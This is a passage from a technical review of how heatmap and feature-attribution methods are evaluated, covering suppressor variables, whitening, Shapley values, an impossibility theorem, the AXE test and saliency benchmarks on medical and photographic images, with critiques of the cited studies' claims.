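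However, their derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, whereas the method uses only the neighbourhood of one input. In a small enough neighbourhood, the features look almost uncorrelated and PatternLocal returns the original weights. Suppose the signal in the sensor example is normally distributed with variance 1, and the neighbours are weighted by a Gaussian curve. The suppressor still gets 80% as much importance as $x_1$ if the curve has a standard deviation of 1, but only 4% if the standard deviation is 10. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width by comparing heatmaps with the known answers on validation images, which ordinary users can't do.

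On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task and most of the RIGID task. For RIGID shapes on smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise in the XOR task, every method except PatternLocal got worse.

The results on the artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives the earth mover's distance from the lesions and the share of importance outside them, so lower is better for both. The last two columns include only values above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

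| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Over the whole map, every method except LIME, including the edge detectors, did better than PatternLocal. PatternLocal had the smallest distance only after the cut at 0.9, and even then integrated gradients put much less of its importance outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the cut more realistic because people tend to look at the strongest regions. Even if it is, that hardly supports their conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods".

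PatternLocal can also mark features the network doesn't use. In the X-ray example from the first section, the tumour tissue always appears together with the cross that the network relies on, so the tumour also covaries with the output. PatternLocal would probably mark both, and a developer would not learn that the network doesn't use the tumour. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the method stays faithful because it uses the model's output rather than the true label, but this doesn't help when two features always occur together. They also note that the method needs aligned training images, which is realistic for brain scans but not for ordinary photographs.

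### Whitening the inputs

Suppressors work because features are correlated, so another idea is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening multiplies the inputs by a matrix $W$ chosen so that the new features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Many matrices do this. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, compared five transforms on 8-by-8 versions of XAI-TRIS:

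- Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation are close relatives that change each pixel as little as possible, by slightly different measures.
- Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels in order and removes from each one what the earlier ones predict.
- Partial regression, which isn't strictly whitening, replaces each pixel with the part that all the others together can't predict.

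They trained new networks on the transformed images and applied 16 attribution methods. On average, the first three transforms brought the scores for smoothed backgrounds nearly up to those for white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less, and the gains varied considerably between attribution methods.

For a linear problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, their calculations gave a different result: only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. The sensor example, with noise of variance 4, gives these weights for the best model:

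| Inputs | Weight at position 1 | Weight at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 |
| Sphering | 0.83 | −0.55 |
| Cholesky, starting with $x_1$ | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| Cholesky, starting with $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Partial regression | 1 | 0 |

Cholesky whitening succeeds if the suppressor happens to come first in the feature order. Clark and colleagues tried only one order, row by row from the top left pixel. They explain that partial regression loses its advantage with more features because each residual then depends on a combination of all the other features. Whitening also removes only linear relationships, which may limit its effect in the nonlinear tasks.

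The suppressor still matters when its weight is zero, because partial regression replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - x_2$ before the data reaches the model. If the second sensor breaks, the predictions are as bad as they would be without partial regression, but the heatmap no longer gives any sign of it. A mark at position 2 would also mean something different from what it meant in the original image, because the new feature there, $x_2 - 0.8x_1 = 0.2d - 0.8s$, contains the signal. Whitening can make a heatmap look more like the reference, but the heatmap then explains a different network with different inputs.

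### Background noise that the network relies on

Some of the scattered background values that denoising methods remove may come from suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that the size of this effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. But the effect is plausible wherever the background and the object share lighting, scanner noise or anatomy. In the stroke scans, for instance, a network could use healthy tissue to infer what normal blood flow looks like in that patient, though nobody has tested whether it did.

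Amplitude can't identify suppressors, because their weights can be larger or smaller than those of informative features. Other filters treat them inconsistently. The LRP rule that counts only positive contributions gives $x_2$ no relevance, since its weight is negative. But if the second sensor recorded $10 - d$, the best model would be $x_1 + x_2 - 10$. For $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 7, and the same rule gives the suppressor 7/11 of the relevance. Averaging the gradient over neighbouring pixels, as FORGrad in effect does, can be worse. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are neighbours, their gradients of 1 and −1 average to 0, which removes the informative pixel as well as the suppressor.

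Two interventions can help tell a suppressor from an error. If a heatmap marks the background of a photograph because the network uses it to correct for lighting, brightening only the background should change the score, while brightening the whole photograph should change it much less. If brightening the background has no effect, the network probably doesn't use it for lighting, and a filter that removes those marks is more likely to be correcting the heatmap.

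## Whether a true explanation exists to compare with

The dispute over suppressors is about an assumption behind every test that uses a reference map. Such a test compares the heatmap for a network $f$ and an input $x$ with a reference map $g$. The score is informative about the attribution method only if a correct map $G(f,x)$ exists, is unique, and is close to $g$. $G$ also has to be independent of any attribution method, since otherwise the test would only compare two methods.

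### Contribution has several meanings

Take the function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), where 0 means that a feature is absent. The score is 1. How much each feature contributed depends on what we ask:

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall without this feature? | 0 | 0 |
| What score does this feature reach alone? | 1 | 1 |
| What is its Shapley value? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

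Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. To compute them, we start with all features absent, add them one at a time, and record how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all $d!$ possible orders of the $d$ features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - f(B_\pi)\big],$$

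where $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In the example, whichever feature comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other.

Integrated gradients can give yet another answer, because the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink where the two features are equal. Software commonly treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero. Under that convention, all the credit goes to $x_2$ if the network computes the maximum as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, but to $x_1$ if it uses the equivalent formula $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

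A network that can identify a cartoon bird by either its wings or its tail behaves like this function. A heatmap that marks both parts would fail a test that removes one part at a time.

The best reply is that every row in the table is correct, because each is the answer to a different question. The correct map is then $G(f,x,q)$, where $q$ is the question, and for many questions we can find it by running the network. The question has to include details such as the size of the change, since varying that size alone reversed the ranking of two methods in the sine example. A ground truth can therefore still exist, but it is less useful for ranking methods, because a method can fail a benchmark when its map is the correct answer to a different question.

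### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the answer to one question may reveal little about another. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

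Suppose a user sees the attributions and wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if feature $j$ increased slightly. Any rule for guessing has two success rates, one for models whose score would rise and one for models whose score would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each rate on the model where the rule does worst, and prove that the two rates add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

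One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare three functions:

- A is simply $x$.
- B climbs to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls with a slope of −1, so it is back at 1 when $x = 1$.
- C equals A from $x = 0.5$ upwards but starts at −3 when $x = 0$.

A and B both gain 1 over the baseline, so every complete method gives both an attribution of 1. But increasing the feature raises A and lowers B. C behaves like A near the input but gets an attribution of 4. The theorem requires a baseline that is not too close to the input and a class of models, such as ReLU networks, flexible enough to bend like this away from the input. The plain gradient avoids the problem, at least for sufficiently small changes.

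This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce anything like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effect about as well as chance in nearly all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image result may have little bearing on how people use heatmaps, because the test changed one pixel at a time and people look at patches. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test groups.

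The theorem also doesn't directly cover LRP, because it assumes that attributions depend only on the function a network computes, while LRP values can also depend on how the layers compute it. This gap in the theorem's coverage is no reason to expect LRP to do better.

The experiment still had a ground truth, which was the network's output on shifted copies of the input. The theorem shows that complete and linear attributions can't replace those outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model many times. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of such cases without false alarms. For a single pixel, the same formula gives about five runs.

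*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed. For the maximum function, one could give the pair of inputs a joint contribution of 1 without specifying how to split it between them.

### Equally accurate networks can use different features

Two networks can be equally accurate on the same images even if one uses the tumour and the other uses the cross. Researchers call a collection of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set. The data don't determine which of these models training will produce, so no reference map based on the data alone can be right for all of them.

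This is a good objection to using planted objects and labelling rules as references, as the planted features that went unused in earlier experiments illustrate. It is weaker against a reference computed from one trained network, because $G$ depends on $f$ and two networks may therefore have different correct maps.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, go further and propose to do without reference maps. They want any evaluation to follow three principles:

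- **Local contextualization:** the preferred explanation may change with the input.
- **Model relativism:** it may change with the model.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** its score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

Using a linear model's weights as the reference for every input violates the first principle, and using a fixed mask for each image violates the second. They also point out that scores based on rank and sign can't distinguish a model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights 0.99 and 0.98. That is a fault of scores that discard magnitudes, and cosine similarity would easily separate the two models. The part-removal reference for the cartoon birds satisfies the first two principles because it changes with both the image and the network. The third principle is more controversial, since it rules out most interventions.

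Their own method, AXE, works on tables of data. For each case, it takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and ignores the rest. It finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features, and uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the case in question. The score is the share of correct guesses. (The printed algorithm doesn't exclude the case itself from its neighbours. Read literally, the version with one neighbour would give almost any explanation a perfect score, so the researchers presumably excluded it.)

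They illustrate this with four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 if the first feature is positive. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names the first feature leads to neighbours that all have output 1, and scores about 1. One that names the second feature leads to neighbours with both outputs, and scores about 0.5.

The main experiment used an attack that hides discrimination. The attacked models decide by race or gender on real cases, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. LIME and SHAP then point to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets on lending and criminal justice, and checked whether each test scored the true explanation above the false ones:

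| Test | Models on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| Change the important features and measure the effect | 7 of 10 |
| Change the unimportant features and measure the effect | 3 of 10 |

The true explanations had AXE scores between 0.955 and 1, and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765. Like LIME and SHAP, the other two tests use artificial inputs, so a model designed to deceive those methods can also deceive the tests. This is a serious risk for anyone who uses deletion tests to audit an uncooperative developer.

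### The reference hidden in a predictive test

AXE has no reference map, but it still defines a right answer by counting a feature as important if the model's output can be predicted from it across the dataset. This is a form of association and has consequences familiar from the suppressor dispute. If a model ignores an exact copy of a feature it uses, an explanation that names the copy scores as well as one that names the feature itself. A lender who wanted to hide the use of race could point to a postcode that closely tracks it, and that explanation might still score well under AXE.

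AXE also has trouble with model relativism. Its score uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanations, so an explanation gets the same score for any two models that make the same predictions on that dataset. In a table version of the X-ray example, where tumour and cross always occur together, naming the tumour would score as well as naming the cross for either network. Telling the networks apart would require an image with only a tumour or only a cross, which is the kind of input that the third principle excludes.

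Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same principles and experiment to equally accurate models. They rightly argue that scoring explanations against a fixed reference favors the same explanation for every model in the set, which hides differences that could help someone choose between them. But they describe AXE as able to distinguish models that make different predictions, and the models in a Rashomon set that are hardest to tell apart are those that make the same predictions.

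Even a test that doesn't use ground truth, such as AXE, has to be validated on cases where the true explanation is known. The researchers knew which feature mattered in the four clusters and in the attacked models because they had built the models that way.

AXE's definition is reasonable for a user who wants to predict a model's decisions on ordinary cases, but the score for one prediction is coarse when there are few neighbours. In a diabetes example with five neighbours, integrated gradients scored 0.8 and LIME 0.6, a difference of one patient.

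### Masks drawn by people

Dembinsky and colleagues report that tests on datasets with annotated or constructed answers are the most common kind of evaluation, and they count 119 publications that propose some version. Many of these tests use masks drawn by people. The masks depend on the image and the people who drew them, but not on the network, so by themselves they measure plausibility.

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight sets of real images for this purpose. In five, people marked the relevant area, such as lung nodules or prohibited items in luggage. In the other three, the outline of the object stands in for a human explanation. The results below are for photographs that a ResNet-18 classified as showing a man or a woman. The first two scores compare the heatmap with the human mask, while insertion tests the heatmap against the network.

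| Method | Overlap (IoU) | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |
| Input times gradient | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.663 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |

Integrated gradients and RISE overlap equally well with the human masks, but RISE has the best insertion score and integrated gradients the worst. Insertion probably favours RISE, which also works by showing the network parts of an image. Even so, overlap with the human masks does not predict the order in the last column.

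In Zhang and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM has the lowest overlap of all six methods on both the lung and the pancreas scans, for both networks, yet they write that it tends to find the relevant regions better than the other methods. They also acknowledge that the pancreas scans may be biased, because the 281 scans with tumours and the 80 without come from different collections. A network could tell the collections apart by image quality, without using the tumour. If so, the low overlap of every method (0.05 to 0.13) might correctly reflect what the network uses.

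### Why tissue outside a lesion may count

Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps for mammograms in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*. Three breast radiologists, guided by pathology reports, drew boxes around the cancers of 1,496 women. A ResNet50 trained on mammograms from these women and an equal number without cancer reached 80% accuracy on the test group. The highest point of the heatmap fell inside a box or within 15 pixels of one in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++. Cerekci and colleagues conclude that such methods often fail to show how a network reaches its decision.

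The boxes show where the cancer is, but they can't establish which parts of the image the network used. A heatmap peak outside a box is an error only if the network used the cancer and not the place the peak marks. A network may need healthy tissue to judge whether a bright patch is unusual for that breast, and in the multiple sclerosis study described earlier, the network couldn't detect lesions without their surroundings. A network may also use a sign far from the cancer that happens to accompany it in these hospitals.

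Each woman's breast appears in two views, and some lesions are clear in only one. If the network detected the cancer in one view, a faithful map of the other could peak anywhere. According to the paper, the network receives the two views as two channels of one image. If so, Grad-CAM would produce a single grid for both views, although the lesion may be in a different place in each.

Excluding the 31% of cancers that the network missed hardly changed the heatmaps' scores, which raises doubts about the heatmaps. They must have pointed to the lesion about as often when the network missed it as when it found it. The network may have responded to the missed lesions too weakly to cross its threshold, or the maps may reflect bright tissue more than the network's evidence. Running the network on one copy of the image with the lesion covered and another with the heatmap's peak covered would help to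 decide between these explanations.

### When human masks are the right reference

A mask drawn by clinicians is the right standard for testing whether a network reasons as clinicians do. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network that calls an image cancerous should base that decision on the lesion and not on artefacts. Hospitals have good reason to want this, because an artefact such as a cross or a scanner's signature may be absent at another hospital, while the disease will look much the same. A radiologist can also check evidence in the lesion against their own judgement.

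But the clinicians' mask is then a standard for the network, and the heatmap is only the tool for checking the network against it. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people can't tell whether an unexpected map comes from a flawed network or a flawed method. A flawed method can also hide a flawed network. If a network uses the cross but an unfaithful method marks the tumour, the heatmap overlaps perfectly with the mask and the hospital is reassured about a bad network. So researchers need to establish by other means that the heatmap is faithful before they use a mask to judge the network.

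The mask also has to fit the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions along two axes. A user can ask about one class ("Why husky?") or a contrast ("Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"), and about a narrow class or a broad group ("Why dog?"). The texture of the fur may separate a husky from a Shih Tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Similarly, a radiologist might circle the whole lump to explain "Why abnormal?" but only its ragged edge to explain "Why cancer and not a benign lump?", so a single mask can't serve as the reference for both.

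They propose four scores for such questions. Each score tracks the relevant class probabilities as the highest-ranked pixels are blacked out, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the five methods ranked in the same order on all four scores. Iterated integrated attributions, which three of the four authors had helped develop, ranked first. The experiment therefore supports the claim that each question needs its own map, but gives little evidence that each needs its own method.

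Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This doesn't follow, because the two scores have different maximum possible values. Their printed formula for "Why dog?" averages the fall in probability over all classes in a group, and they selected groups with at least five classes. Since probabilities add up to at most 1, the average can't exceed 0.2, yet they report values up to 46.57. If these are percentages, the calculation must have differed from the printed formula.

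### From artificial images to real ones

The remaining objection is that the reference is correct only for an artificial task. A benchmark gives us $G$ for one network and one set of images, both different from the user's. A method that finds white squares on a black background may not find the evidence for a bird in a forest.

The evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it is discouraging. Scores in the letters-and-boxes benchmark fell when photographs replaced the black background. Some methods' errors differed greatly between hand-built networks and networks trained for the same task. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME beat chance on some simple tabular datasets, but that success did not carry over to images.

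Rankings don't even transfer reliably between sets of real images. In *Saliency-Bench*, with ResNet-18, integrated gradients had the worst pointing score of the six methods on six of the eight datasets, but the best on everyday objects. That comparison uses human masks, so it measures plausibility, and faithfulness rankings might be more stable. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the best method on one dataset will be the best on another.

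The experiment with watermarked bird photographs and randomised labels comes closest to connecting tests that have a known ground truth with ordinary image classifiers. No method did consistently well on it, but the networks had learned an unusually simple rule. A network that identifies birds by their shape and plumage might be harder to explain, or it might be easier if its evidence covers larger areas.

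A more direct test would rank several methods on artificial images, then rank them again on a network trained on photographs, using realistic interventions such as replacing an object with plausible background. If the two rankings agreed across several networks, benchmark results would deserve more weight. The ranking on photographs would also have limits, since someone has to choose which objects to replace and what to replace them with.

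Until then, artificial images, like hand-built networks, are better for ruling out a method than for showing that it works. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish evaluating a method under special conditions from evaluating an explanation where someone uses it, and only the second shows whether that explanation is good.
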